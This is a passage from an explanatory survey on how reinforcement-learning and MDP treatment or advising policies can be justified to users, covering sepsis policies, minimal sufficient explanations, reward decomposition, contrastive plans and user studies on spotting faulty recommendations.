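Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and more of those patients die. If the state does not fully capture how ill a patient is, the treatment will look harmful. The 2019 guidelines therefore advise readers to ask whether the system had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. Someone who knows the disease has to judge this, because it cannot be determined statistically.

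A model can also lose information that the hospital did record. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and trained a policy, then repeated the process four times with the same patients and algorithm, changing only the random starting point for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14 per cent. A doctor who saw just one of these policies could not have known that most of its advice depended on an arbitrary starting point.

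Sun and Tang replaced the clusters with a neural network that summarises all of a patient's earlier measurements and treatments. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for hidden differences between patients by looking for effects that should not exist. For example, they checked whether following the policy was linked to whether patients died in odd- or even-numbered blocks of time. A link would suggest that something outside the data was distorting the results.

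Even so, their model did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled that source. A doctor who knows that a surgeon has just drained an abscess has good reason to reconsider the policy's advice, if they also know that the policy does not account for the drainage.

### Treatments that doctors rarely tried

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records contain almost no untreated patients who were equally ill, so there is almost no evidence against leaving them untreated, and doing so can get a higher estimated value than treatments with known bad results. A doctor would spot this advice immediately, but would find it much harder to spot a slightly wrong dose that rests on equally little evidence.

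The AI Clinician's designers tried to avoid the problem by limiting the policy to actions that doctors took fairly often. In their reply, they reported that more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third of the total, 5 per cent of patients or fewer had received it.

Later systems build a stricter limit into the learning itself. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) explains that batch-constrained Q-learning stops the algorithm from assigning values to actions that do not appear in the data. Sun and Tang used a version that rules out any action doctors would be unlikely to take in a given state. Their policies still distributed treatments very differently from how doctors did, and they acknowledge that this may limit the policies' clinical use. *Attention-Based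 Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) adds synthetic data and rationales written by a language model, but neither provides new evidence about how real patients respond to rare treatments.

Kalimouttou and colleagues reduced the 25 actions to one yes-or-no choice, so there are far more cases of each option. Their policy still differs greatly from normal practice. In records from 227 hospitals outside the group that supplied the training data, it would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of patients, while doctors had started it in 31 per cent. After adjustment for measured differences between patients, the odds of dying were 19 per cent lower when treatment matched the policy. This result is better evidence than the AI Clinician's dose graph, but it also comes from old records. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, told CHEST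 Physician that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### Good on average, worse in hard cases

Researchers can test a policy on simulated patients without risking anyone's life. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that were trained on fixed records and then tested in a simulator. With one learning method, policies for groups of similar patients did worse than a single policy for everyone, even though each could in principle have been identical to the general policy. Tailoring a policy to a group therefore does not always improve it. A simulator is also a model, so it can have model errors of its own.

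In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found a fault that an average score had hidden. Their system recommends fluids and vasopressors by comparing a patient with similar past patients. Across 6,928 patients, its advice scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions, but among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower. The gap between the advice and the doctors' decisions in this group was not statistically significant, but the drop relative to other patients was. Severity alone made little difference, so the problem seems to lie with complicated cases, where doctors most want help.

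The team then gave 228 critical care physicians a set of complex cases, for which five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Always following the system's single recommendation would have produced an optimal choice 31.8 per cent of the time. Physicians chose optimally 56.3 per cent of the time when they saw that recommendation and 47.1 per cent of the time without advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

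When the recommendation was poor, physicians often did well by choosing a dose close to it. But they also became 18.8 percentage points more likely to choose exactly what the system recommended, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and bad advice. Their own knowledge of sepsis helped them correct some of the errors, but not all.

Unusual advice is especially hard to judge, because a policy that improves on current practice has to differ from it. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* notes that sepsis resuscitation arguably has no ground truth, and that doctors have to separate new and better ideas from harmful ones, possibly without any explanation. The AI Clinician's preference for less fluid and more vasopressor could have been either. To decide, a doctor would want to know what outcome the model predicted for each treatment and how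 many similar patients had received it.

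## How can a recommendation be justified from the model that produced it?

A model that recommends an action already contains predictions of what the action will lead to. Khan and colleagues found a way to extract these predictions from any Markov decision process (MDP) and select the smallest set that shows the action is best according to the model. They call this set a minimal sufficient explanation. The designer of the MDP does not have to write anything extra, as long as its variables have names that people can understand.

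### Counting future outcomes

The Bellman equation gives the value of a policy as a single total. To break that total down, the Waterloo method counts how often the policy will bring about each state. This count is the state's occupancy frequency, the expected number of times the policy reaches it from a given start. If s₀ is the starting state, the frequencies λ satisfy:

λ(s′) = δ(s′, s₀) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) λ(s), summing over all states s

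The first part, δ(s′, s₀), is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise, so it counts the visit with which the process begins. The sum adds the visits that come from other states. Each state contributes its own frequency multiplied by the probability of moving from there to s′. The value of the policy is then the sum of each frequency times the reward that goes with it:

V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) R(s, π(s))

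In the two-term example, a student who takes Foundations and then follows the policy can expect 0.7 passes in Foundations, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 passes in Advanced and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 passes in Seminar. The value is:

(0.7 × 10) + (0.56 × 40) + (0.27 × 10) = 7 + 22.4 + 2.7 = 32.1

The total is still 32.1, but each part of it now belongs to an outcome that the student would recognise. A policy's return is a linear function of these frequencies, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists as a crucial property of them. Because the total is a sum, a program can report one part and leave out another without recalculating anything.

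### From millions of states to a few statements

If the course adviser's explanation had a separate statement for every state, it would contain 117.4 million statements. Khan and colleagues avoid this by using a factored MDP, which describes each state by a set of variables. They also split the reward into reward variables, one for the six electives and one for the three areas.

Every state in which the student finishes with six electives earns the same amount on the first reward variable, whatever the grades, so the program adds up the frequencies of those states and treats them as one outcome. Each of the two reward variables has two possible values, which leaves only four outcomes: six electives, fewer than six electives, three areas, and fewer than three areas.

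Calculating the frequencies is the slow part, and in the worst case the work grows with the cube of the number of states. The team reduced this work with decision diagrams, which store states with identical numbers only once. Once the policy and the second-best action were known, an explanation took about a second on an ordinary laptop of the time.

The program then puts each outcome into one of three sentence templates:

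- This action is the only one likely to take you to the outcome, about λ times, which is higher (or lower) than any other action.
- This action is likely to take you to the outcome about λ times, which is as high (or low) as any other action.
- This action is likely to take you to the outcome about λ times.

It uses the first template when the recommended action has the highest or lowest frequency by a wide margin, which the team set at twice the next highest. It uses the second when the margin is smaller, and the third in all other cases. The second template can wrongly suggest a tie. If one action leads to an outcome 0.86 times and the next best only 0.5 times, the student reads that the first action's frequency is "as high as any other action".

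One true sentence of this kind proves very little, because the program could also fill in a favourable template for Survey, which gives the student 0.9 passes this term, more than Foundations does. An earlier version of the system, which Khan and colleagues described in 2008, also used outcomes that a domain expert had listed. It could fill in more than 450 templates for a student who had not yet taken any electives. The team had rules for ordering them, but no way of knowing how many were enough.

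### Choosing the fewest statements

An explanation is sufficient if the statements in it would make the recommended action the best one even on the most pessimistic view of everything it leaves out. Khan and colleagues give the value of an explanation as:

V_E = Σ λᵢ rᵢ (for outcomes included) + Σ λⱼ r_min (for outcomes left out)

Here rᵢ is the reward for an outcome, and r_min is the lowest reward that the same reward variable can give. The recommended action's true value can't be below V_E, so if V_E is higher than the value of every other action, the recommended action must be the best.

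The pessimism matters when some rewards are negative. Suppose one action has an even chance of gaining 10 points or losing 30, while another changes nothing. The first is worth −10 and the second 0. If we counted only the statement that the first action gains 10 points half the time, the total would be +5, which would seem to prove that the first action is better. Counting the lowest reward, −30, for the other half of the time brings V_E down to −10, so the statement no longer seems to prove this.

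To find the smallest sufficient set, the program calculates how much including each outcome would raise V_E, a gain of λ(r − r_min). It adds outcomes from the largest gain to the smallest until V_E exceeds the value of the second-best action. This order requires the fewest statements because the gain from one statement does not depend on which others are included. If the program has to include every outcome, V_E equals the action's full value.

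For the student choosing Foundations, the lowest reward is 0 and the statement about Advanced is worth 22.4. This exceeds Survey's total of 18, so the statement is enough to justify the choice. The recommendation alone did not include Advanced. With the explanation, the program would tell the student that Foundations is the only action likely to lead to a pass in that course, about 0.56 times.

Poupart and colleagues give an example from course advising with a reward of 100 for meeting each requirement:

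| Outcome | Reward | Frequency with best action | Frequency with second-best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six electives passed | 100 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Fewer than six passed | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Three areas covered | 100 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Fewer than three covered | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| **Total value** | | **162** | **93** |

The statement about areas has the largest gain, 95. Since 95 is more than 93, the program stops there and tells the student only that the recommended courses are likely to cover three areas.

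Yet this action wins mainly because it gives a better chance of passing six electives, which accounts for 42 points of its 69-point lead. The better chance of covering three areas accounts for the other 27. The program sorts statements by how much they add to the value of the recommended action, so an advantage that the rival largely shares can come first. A student deciding between the two actions would probably learn more from the statement about electives, even though it is worth only 67 and would not be sufficient on its own.

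The number of statements also depends on the second-best action, which the student never hears about. If that action led to six electives 0.28 times instead of 0.25, its total would be 96, and the program would need both statements.

### What a designer can learn

A designer can add the same amount to every reward, or multiply them all by the same positive number, without changing which policy is best. Khan and colleagues prove that these changes don't alter the minimal sufficient explanation either.

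In the example above, suppose the designer adds 50 to every reward, so that meeting a requirement earns 150 and missing it earns 50. The best action is now worth 262 and the second-best 193. The statement about areas contributes 0.95 × 150 = 142.5. The other three outcomes have frequencies that add up to 1.05 and count at the new minimum of 50, so they contribute 1.05 × 50 = 52.5. V_E is therefore 195. All three totals have risen by 100, so the statement about areas is still enough.

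This helps with debugging because a designer often changes many numbers at once. If the explanation for a state changes after an edit, the designer knows the edit did more than rescale the rewards. But the proof assumes that the frequencies add up to the same total under every policy. In a hospital model where some treatments lead to earlier discharge, adding a constant to each day's reward would favour longer stays, which could change the best policy.

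The method can also reveal a solution error. If the program includes every statement and V_E is still below the value of another action, the recommended action is not the best one for the model. This check is only as accurate as the frequencies and action values it uses. Khan points out that designers can also use the method with policies from approximate algorithms. However, if the values in the explanation come from the same approximation, the check could miss the error.

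When a model contains errors, an explanation can only show an expert where to look. It identifies the requirement that matters most to the recommended action's value in the current state, so the expert can start with the part of the model that produced it instead of adjusting parameters throughout a model with millions of states.

### A proof the student cannot follow

Poupart and colleagues leave the rewards out of the explanation because people find them hard to grasp. The student in their example therefore doesn't see the 100 points for covering three areas or the second-best action's value of 93. The sentence is sufficient because 95 is greater than 93, but only the program has both numbers, so the student has to trust that one sentence is enough.

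Printing the 93 would let the student follow the proof, but the proof would still depend on the model being correct. It would work just as well if the 80 per cent pass rate in Advanced were a typing error. In *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot justify the transition model or the reward function, because it uses no outside knowledge.

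Somebody could dispute the 0.56 in the explanation, but it combines the pass rates of two courses and is not the figure that someone entered. A lecturer in Advanced would know if hardly anyone passed the course, and might object to 0.56 for that reason. But if the true pass rate for Advanced were 60 per cent, the correct figure would be 0.42, and few lecturers know what share of the students who start Foundations go on to pass Advanced. The further ahead an outcome lies, the more probabilities its frequency combines, and the harder it is to check for anyone with experience of only one step.

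The method is also less useful when a policy has only one goal. The AI Clinician's only reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. A statement about death would never have any gain, since death already earns the lowest reward, so the minimal sufficient explanation for every patient would be that the recommended dose is likely to lead to survival about so many times. The doctor would usefully learn what outcome the model predicted, but not whether the dose was meant to raise blood pressure or avoid fluid overload, or how many similar patients had received it.

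### How many statements it takes

Khan and colleagues calculated explanations for 182 starting states in the course-advising model. One statement was enough in 134 of them, and the other 48 needed two. These counts are less impressive than they look beside the maximum of four, because no state could have needed more than two. For each requirement, the statement about missing it has no gain, so including it never helps.

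For a harder test, the team adapted an existing system that prompts people with dementia through handwashing, simplifying it by assuming that the program always knows exactly what the person is doing. This model has three reward variables with 19 possible values in total, three of which are minimums and can be ignored. Across 382 randomly generated starting states, no explanation needed more than six statements. The most common lengths were two statements (142 states) and four (119).

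Explanations were usually longer when the decision was closer. In course advising, the second-best action was worth on average 46 per cent as much as the best when the explanation needed one statement, and 81 per cent when it needed two. A long explanation is therefore a sign that another action would do nearly as well. Users would need to be told this, because they could easily mistake a longer list of reasons for a stronger case.

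*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) objects that minimal sufficient explanations can be long and can be unsuitable for non-technical users, who may not understand utility. The results for these two models, at least, give little support to the complaint about length, and the sentences never mention utility. The frequencies are a bigger obstacle. One handwashing explanation justifies staying silent on the grounds that this is likely to lead to clean, dry hands about 0.71 times and to "NoPrompt" about 12.71 times.

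The figure 12.71 is a discounted count, though a caregiver would naturally read it as the number of times the system will stay silent. The handwashing model has a horizon of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, so the frequencies of all its states add up to only about 19.9. The 0.71 is also ambiguous, because for an event that can happen only once it could mean a 71 per cent chance that the event happens immediately, or that the event is certain to happen about seven steps later. Khan and colleagues suggest telling users about the discount factor if a frequency looks odd. They also offer a mathematically equivalent reading, in which the process has a 5 per cent chance of ending at every step, but this would probably puzzle a caregiver just as much.

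### Naming the most important variable

Other researchers were working on explanations for power-plant operators, who must take in a lot of information quickly in an emergency. In *An Intelligent Assistant for Power Plants based on Factored MDPs*, Reyes, Spaan and Sucar describe a program that recommends when to open or close the water and steam valves. The operator decides whether to follow the advice.

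In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues started with explanations that an expert had written by hand for trainee operators. One told the trainee to close the feed-water valve because the plant was not generating electricity. The team tested the explanations on ten people with different levels of experience, who all practised on a simulator that corrected their mistakes. Only one group also received the explanations, and that group did significantly better when participants later faced similar emergencies without help.

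This result is encouraging, but the sample was only ten people. The experiment also measured how well people learned the policy, and trainees given good explanations could learn a faulty policy just as well.

Writing explanations by hand takes an expert a long time, so the team looked for a way to automate it. They noticed that the expert always built an explanation around one variable, such as electricity generation. To find this relevant variable, their program changes one variable at a time while keeping the rest of the current state fixed, and measures how much the value of the state changes:

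relevance(X) = max V(s′) − min V(s′), over the states s′ that differ from the current state in X at most

In a student's last term, for example, the state is worth 32 if the student has passed Foundations and 9 if not, so the relevance of having passed Foundations is 23. If two variables tie, the program counts how often changing each would change the recommended action, and picks the one with the higher count.

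In ten test cases, the program chose the same variable as the expert every time. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) compared the two rules on 30 states and found strong general agreement with the expert. They preferred the rule based on value because its results were more specific.

Elizalde and colleagues identify something about the present situation, while the Waterloo explanation describes future outcomes. An operator in an emergency may well find information about the present more useful, because it shows which instrument to look at. But a variable can greatly affect value without affecting the decision. Suppose some students hold a scholarship worth 100 points whatever courses they take. The scholarship would have the highest relevance of any variable, although the adviser would recommend the same courses to students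 without it. The rule that counts changes in the recommended action avoids this mistake, but the program uses it only to break ties.

Khan calls these explanations reconstructive, meaning that they do not follow the reasoning that led to the decision, and doubts that they would help with debugging. This is a little harsh, since the relevant variable does come from the model's own values. The criticism applies better to the surrounding text, because the program takes its description of the valve and its function from a separate knowledge base. If the model recommended closing a valve because of a wrong probability, the trainee would still read a correct account of what the valve is for, which would make the bad advice look well founded.

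A relevant variable also has to be in the model. Reyes and colleagues give the example of a sudden drop in the plant's electrical load. The drop displaces water into the steam drum and raises its level, so the usual control system closes the feed-water valve even though the drum needs more water. The available sensors may not detect the lost load directly, so the researchers planned to add it to the model as a hidden variable with an estimated probability. Without it, the program could only select from the variables it had, such as drum pressure, and would never identify the real cause. If an experienced operator thought the program had highlighted the wrong variable, that would be a useful clue that something was missing from the model.

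Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, criticise both methods as heuristics that are quick to compute but usually examine only one part of an MDP. Elizalde and colleagues vary the state, even if the altered state could never follow from the current one, and the Waterloo group looks at outcomes with extreme rewards. Nashed and colleagues instead represent the whole calculation as a causal model and look for the variables whose current values caused the action. They can then explain the same decision in several ways, for example by the state or by the rewards. In a user study, people preferred these explanations to those from existing heuristic methods. This preference doesn't show whether the explanations would also make people better at spotting a faulty recommendation, which is still unclear.

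### What students thought of the explanations

Khan and colleagues tested their course-advising explanations on 37 computer science students at Waterloo. Each student saw five recommendations with explanations, three from the program and two of the kind that human advisers give. The team had reworded the program's explanations to sound more natural. According to one explanation, taking two specific courses gave the student about a 79 per cent chance of completing six electives, as high as with any other combination, and about a 74 per cent chance of covering three named areas.

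With three program explanations per student, the team collected 111 sets of answers about them:

| Response to the program's explanations | Share of 111 |
| --- | --- |
| Could understand it without other information | 59% (65) |
| Believed it was accurate | 76% (84) |
| Got extra information that helped with the decision | 71% (79) |
| Wanted information beyond the explanation | 69% (77) |
| Disagreed with the recommendation at first | 23% (26) |

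Most of those who could not understand an explanation on its own wanted to know either the frequencies for other actions or how the team had calculated the probabilities. A few asked how many students' records the figures came from. The proof depends partly on the frequencies for other actions, and anyone judging whether a probability is reliable would need to know the number of records.

In 9 of the 26 cases of disagreement, the explanation persuaded the student to accept the recommendation. In most of the other 17, the student's decision depended on something the model left out, such as their interests, their career plans or how difficult they would find a course. Khan and colleagues conclude that these students needed a richer model and that no explanation could have changed their minds.

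The team also asked students to compare the program's explanations with the advisers':

| | Program only | Adviser only | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most convincing | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| Most trustworthy | 16% | 38% | 46% |

For ease of understanding, 65 per cent of students preferred the adviser's explanation alone, and 32 per cent thought having both would be easier. Most students said they would use the program to plan their courses: 86 per cent from home, 89 per cent before seeing an adviser and 70 per cent afterwards. Many of those who would not use it afterwards expected the adviser to have already taken the program's information into account.

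It makes sense to want both explanations, because an adviser knows things that are not in the model, and the program can calculate chances that an adviser could only guess at. If the two disagreed, the student would have a reason to ask questions, but they would be less likely to disagree if the adviser relied on the program too. When the team showed advisers the program's explanations, the advisers said the probabilities would help them confirm or correct their impressions of which courses were easy or hard. This would improve their advice if the probabilities were right, but a wrong one might lead an adviser to give up a correct belief, and the student would then hear the same mistake from both.

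The study's main limitation is that it did not test whether students could recognise a faulty recommendation. Students believed 76 per cent of the explanations, but the study does not show how many they would have believed if the pass rates had been wrong. It also cannot show whether the nine students who changed their minds were right to do so. They might have recognised good advice, or they might have given up a sound objection because the program quoted a percentage. The team could have distinguished these possibilities by secretly changing some pass rates and checking whether students trusted those explanations less.

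The 17 disagreements that remained are the study's best evidence about verification, because most pointed to a real gap in the model. But students already knew their own interests and career plans, and many would presumably have rejected the recommendation without any explanation. To show that the explanation helped students notice these gaps, the study would have needed a group that saw only the recommendation.

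Many students also wanted to ask why the recommended courses were better than the ones they had in mind. The team later extended the program to fill in the same statements for a student's preferred action.

### Explaining to convince

Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith argue in *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes* that Khan and colleagues chose the wrong goal. They think a proof that covers enough of the expected reward may convince people who understand probabilistic planning, but that ordinary students reason poorly about probabilities and may dislike being told their chance of failure. Dodson and colleagues designed their course adviser, at the University of Kentucky, to produce the true statements that students would find most convincing.

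For each course the student could take next term, their program compares the value of taking it after the recommended course with the value of taking it after each alternative. It then lists the next courses that benefit most. For the student in the two-term example, the explanation would be something like "Foundations will best prepare you for Advanced". Dodson and colleagues focus on the next decision because people tend to give much more weight to rewards that come soon. In rare cases the comparison does not single out the recommended course, and the program instead reports that this course has the greatest expected reward.

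Khan reports that in a later user study by the Kentucky group, people were more accepting of the Kentucky explanations than of the Waterloo ones. That fits with the Waterloo students' view that advisers were easier to understand. But Khan's goal was to help experts find out whether the model was correct. If the goal were acceptance, Khan points out, a program could exploit people's biases. It could do so without making a false statement about the policy, by expressing great confidence, comparing the recommendation with extreme alternatives, adding irrelevant details or rescaling the rewards so that nothing looked like a loss.

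Dodson and colleagues do not go that far, and they say they are not trying to establish whether the model is right. Their sentence about Foundations is probably more useful to a first-year student than "about 0.56 times", but it contains no number, so a lecturer who knew that hardly anyone passed Advanced would find nothing in it to dispute.

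## How can a user ask why another action was not chosen?

A student who hears that Foundations will best prepare them for Advanced may still want to know why Survey is a worse choice. Researchers call the answer a contrastive explanation because it compares the recommended action with a particular alternative.

Khan and colleagues' extended program compares two actions by filling in its sentence templates for each. A student in the two-term example would learn that Foundations leads on average to about 0.7 passes this term, 0.56 in Advanced and 0.27 in Seminar. For Survey, the figures are 0.9, 0 and 0.9. The expected total is 1.8 passes for Survey and 1.53 for Foundations. A student who just wants to pass courses would therefore do better with Survey, but could not tell this from the figures for Foundations alone.

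The student also needs the rewards, because these figures don't show how the program weighs a pass in Advanced against the extra passes that come with Survey.

### Splitting the difference by objective

Reward decomposition keeps a separate total for each kind of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use the fact that when the reward is a sum of several types, the action value is too:

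Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … , with one term for each type of reward

To compare two actions, they subtract the terms one by one. Suppose that 10 of the 40 points for Advanced are for passing a course and the other 30 are for completing the degree requirement. Then the comparison is:

| Type of reward | Foundations | Survey | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing a course this term | 7.0 | 9.0 | −2.0 |
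| Passing a course next term | 8.3 | 9.0 | −0.7 |
| Completing the requirement | 16.8 | 0 | +16.8 |
| **Total** | **32.1** | **18.0** | **+14.1** |

Foundations does slightly worse on passing courses in both terms, so the case for it depends entirely on the requirement. Completing the requirement is worth 30 points in the model, but if it were worth less than about 5 to the student, Survey would be the better choice. From this, the student can work out when to ignore the advice.

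Subtracting would also put the electives first in the Waterloo example where the minimal sufficient explanation mentioned only the three subject areas.

Some reward functions have more than ten types, and a full list of differences could overwhelm people, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it. Suppose a fuller advising model gave Foundations an advantage of 8 points for career preparation, 5 for the degree requirement and 1 for interest, and a disadvantage of 9 for workload and 1 for time of day. The disadvantages total 10. The program adds advantages from the largest down until they exceed this total, so it lists career preparation and the degree requirement, which total 13. It then lists the fewest disadvantages that show why both advantages are needed. Workload is enough, because its 9 points outweigh the 8 for career preparation alone.

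The Waterloo method has to assume the worst case for every outcome it leaves out. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the disadvantages that the model predicts, so their explanations are shorter and the student also learns about the heavy workload.

### When the parts do not belong together

The separate totals are meaningful only if they all describe the same future. An earlier learning method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), calculates each total as if the agent (the program choosing the actions) would then do whatever was best for that one type of reward. For a student who has passed Foundations, HRA would calculate the total for passing courses as if the student took Seminar next term, worth 9 points, and the total for the requirement as if the student took Advanced, worth 24. These add up to 33, but the student can take only one course, and the best available is worth 32.

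In a small grid game that Juozapaitis and colleagues used as a test, this mistake led an agent trained with HRA to keep walking into a wall when it was directly below the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the agent's total for gold was calculated as if it could still collect some gold first.

The solution is to choose the next action by the overall total and then update every separate total for that same action. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that this gives the right values when the algorithm stores a value for every state and action. They have only experimental evidence for neural networks, though the errors fell almost to zero in the grid game.

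*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a check that HRA learned to drive on a simulated highway about as well as a method that did not split the rewards. This is a useful test of the driving but provides little evidence about the explanations, because HRA's separate totals can be wrong even when the agent performs well.

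Correct totals can reveal faults in a reward function. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues expected a lander close to the ground to choose its actions mostly to avoid crashing. Instead, its choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, extra points that designers add to speed up learning. Here, the lander earned them for flying slowly and getting nearer to the landing pad. The researchers also noticed that HRA predicted large positive totals for penalties, which cannot add up to a positive number, and traced the error to the software that trained the network. They made both discoveries while using the method themselves, and an outsider might have missed them.

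According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), explanations based on expected outcomes more often describe future states (16 works) than rewards (10 works). A table of rewards does not show the probabilities, which is one reason to describe states as well. The student sees 16.8 points for the requirement, but not the 80 per cent pass rate used to calculate them. Decomposing the reward also does not help to explain a policy like the AI Clinician, whose only reward was for survival.

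### Comparing whole plans

A single action can be hard to judge apart from the plan it belongs to. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) compares complete policies. Its example is a robot that delivers packages in a building and tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. The robot might take a long route and explain that a different route would save 5 minutes but add 0.4 expected collisions, and that this is not worth the extra risk.

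To find that other route, the program picks one objective, such as travel time, and looks for the best policy that improves on it by a set amount. It describes each policy by x(s, a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, which is a version of the occupancy frequency. It then solves:

minimise Σ x(s, a) C(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) T(s, a) ≤ θ

Here C is the cost of an action, with less weight than usual on travel time. T is the time the action takes, and θ is a limit below the original plan's travel time. Further constraints ensure that the frequencies belong to a real policy that chooses one action in each state. The program repeats this for collisions and intrusiveness. If it can't improve an objective, it tells the user that the plan is already the best possible for that objective.

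The designer has to choose the size of the improvement. If it is too small, the two routes will be nearly identical, and the user will learn very little from comparing them.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 for every second of travel, and had to decide whether the robot's plan was the best one at those prices. In half the scenarios it was not, because the robot had used different weights. Everyone saw the plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, but only 50 participants also saw the alternatives.

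The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with explanations. This does not mean that people were 3.8 times as likely to be right. The regression results imply roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| | Robot's plan was best | Another plan was better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% |

This is better evidence about verification than the Waterloo study provides, because the researchers included bad plans and knew which ones they were. People missed more than half of the bad plans when they saw no alternative, but when shown one, they could calculate for themselves which plan was better. For instance, if a minute is worth $2 and a collision costs $10, a route that saves 5 minutes and adds 0.4 collisions is $6 better.

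Explanations also raised people's confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. However, Sukkerd and colleagues found that people were almost equally confident about good and bad plans, even though they made more mistakes on the bad ones. A user's confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether the robot had the right priorities.

The study tested only one kind of model error, a reward function that did not match the user's preferences. The estimates of time and collisions were correct. If the robot had underestimated the danger of a corridor, the comparison would have contained the same mistake, and participants could not have noticed it from the figures given. Real users also seldom know exactly how much a collision matters to them.

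### An argument for one course

The Kentucky advising program compares the recommended course with every alternative when it builds its explanation, but it shows the student only the conclusion. Dodson and colleagues call the result an argument because it is meant to persuade the student that the advice is good. They reserve "explanation" for cases where both sides already agree that it is.

As well as the model, the program uses 2,693 grades from 955 past students. It searches for results associated with better grades in the recommended course and selects the most encouraging ones. In an example from Dodson and colleagues, 65 per cent of students with a good grade in introductory programming did well in the next course, compared with 46 per cent of all students who took it. The program would tell a student with such a grade that they are more likely to do well.

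That is true, but about 15 per cent of both groups did poorly, and the student does not learn that the good grade made no difference to this risk. The student also does not learn how people with the same grade did in other courses, which someone choosing between two courses needs to know.

In *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising*, Mattei, Dodson and colleagues showed the program's advice for two fictional students to 65 people in computer science classes and 130 in psychology classes. About 40 per cent of the computer science group and 50 per cent of the psychology group wanted to try out "what if" scenarios, such as rearranging the proposed courses and comparing how long it would take to graduate. Fewer than 8 per cent of the computer science group, and nobody in the psychology group, wanted more numbers.

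The ten advisers in the study were less enthusiastic. They generally considered the advice correct (median rating 4 out of 5), but seven said they would rarely or never use the program or recommend it. They felt the program left out things they would discuss in person, such as whether a struggling student should change subject. Seven advisers ranked comparisons with past students as the least important part of advising, though many students said such comparisons mattered to them.

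These are opinions about sample advice on paper. Mattei and colleagues did not test whether the arguments helped anyone choose better courses, or whether students would have noticed a wrong recommendation from the program. The demand for what-if scenarios is still informative, because a student who can change the plan can raise objections its designers did not expect.

### Finding where the policy would act differently

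PolicyExplainer lets users click on an action to ask why the policy chose it, or drag from that action to another to ask why the policy didn't choose the other one. In *Why?* (2022), Mishra, Soni and colleagues answer these questions with a decision tree trained to imitate the policy. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. For a "why not?" question, the program finds the most similar state in which the policy would take the user's preferred action, and shows the tests that lead to each choice.

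One example is a robot that can carry two boxes but has learned to carry only one. A user who asks why the robot moved east instead of picking up a second box learns that it picks up boxes only when it is carrying nothing. The user now understands the robot's behaviour, but still doesn't know whether carrying one box is safer or just a bad habit from training.

Reward decomposition would show the expected gains and losses from picking up the second box, whereas a decision tree shows only the conditions under which the robot would pick it up. Such conditions can still be useful to a doctor. In the program's HIV treatment example, the policy chooses one of two kinds of drug, both or neither, based on six measurements such as the number of infected cells and the strength of the immune response. If the policy withheld treatment because of a measurement the doctor considered irrelevant, the doctor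 would have good reason to question it.

The program's choice of the most similar state depends on how it measures similarity. Mishra and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the two sets of measurements. Unless designers put the measurements on comparable scales, one that runs into the thousands will count for far more than one between 0 and 1. The program may then compare the patient with someone doctors would not consider similar.

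The tree is also a second model, so it may not represent the policy faithfully. In the three test problems, it chose the same action as the policy in at least 99 per cent of states, but the two can agree for different reasons. If two measurements nearly always rise together, the tree might test one while the policy depends on the other, and the difference would appear only in an unusual patient in whom just one of them rose.

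Ten graduate students compared PolicyExplainer's visual answers with text from an older method, using a simple problem in which a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger. They found the visual answers easier to understand and said they trusted them more. "Why not?" questions took them 58.5 seconds on average with PolicyExplainer and 86.9 with text, not counting the text explanations they gave up on. They correctly understood the explanations they finished in both formats, so the main drawback of the long text was the effort it took.

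Three HIV researchers also liked the program, and one said that the "why not?" question made them consider other possibilities. One suggested showing how confident the system was instead of its action values, which would be sensible because an action value of 40 means little to a clinician. Mishra and colleagues did not plant errors in the HIV policy, so the researchers' approval does not show whether they would have found one.

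### Asking a supply chain "what if?"

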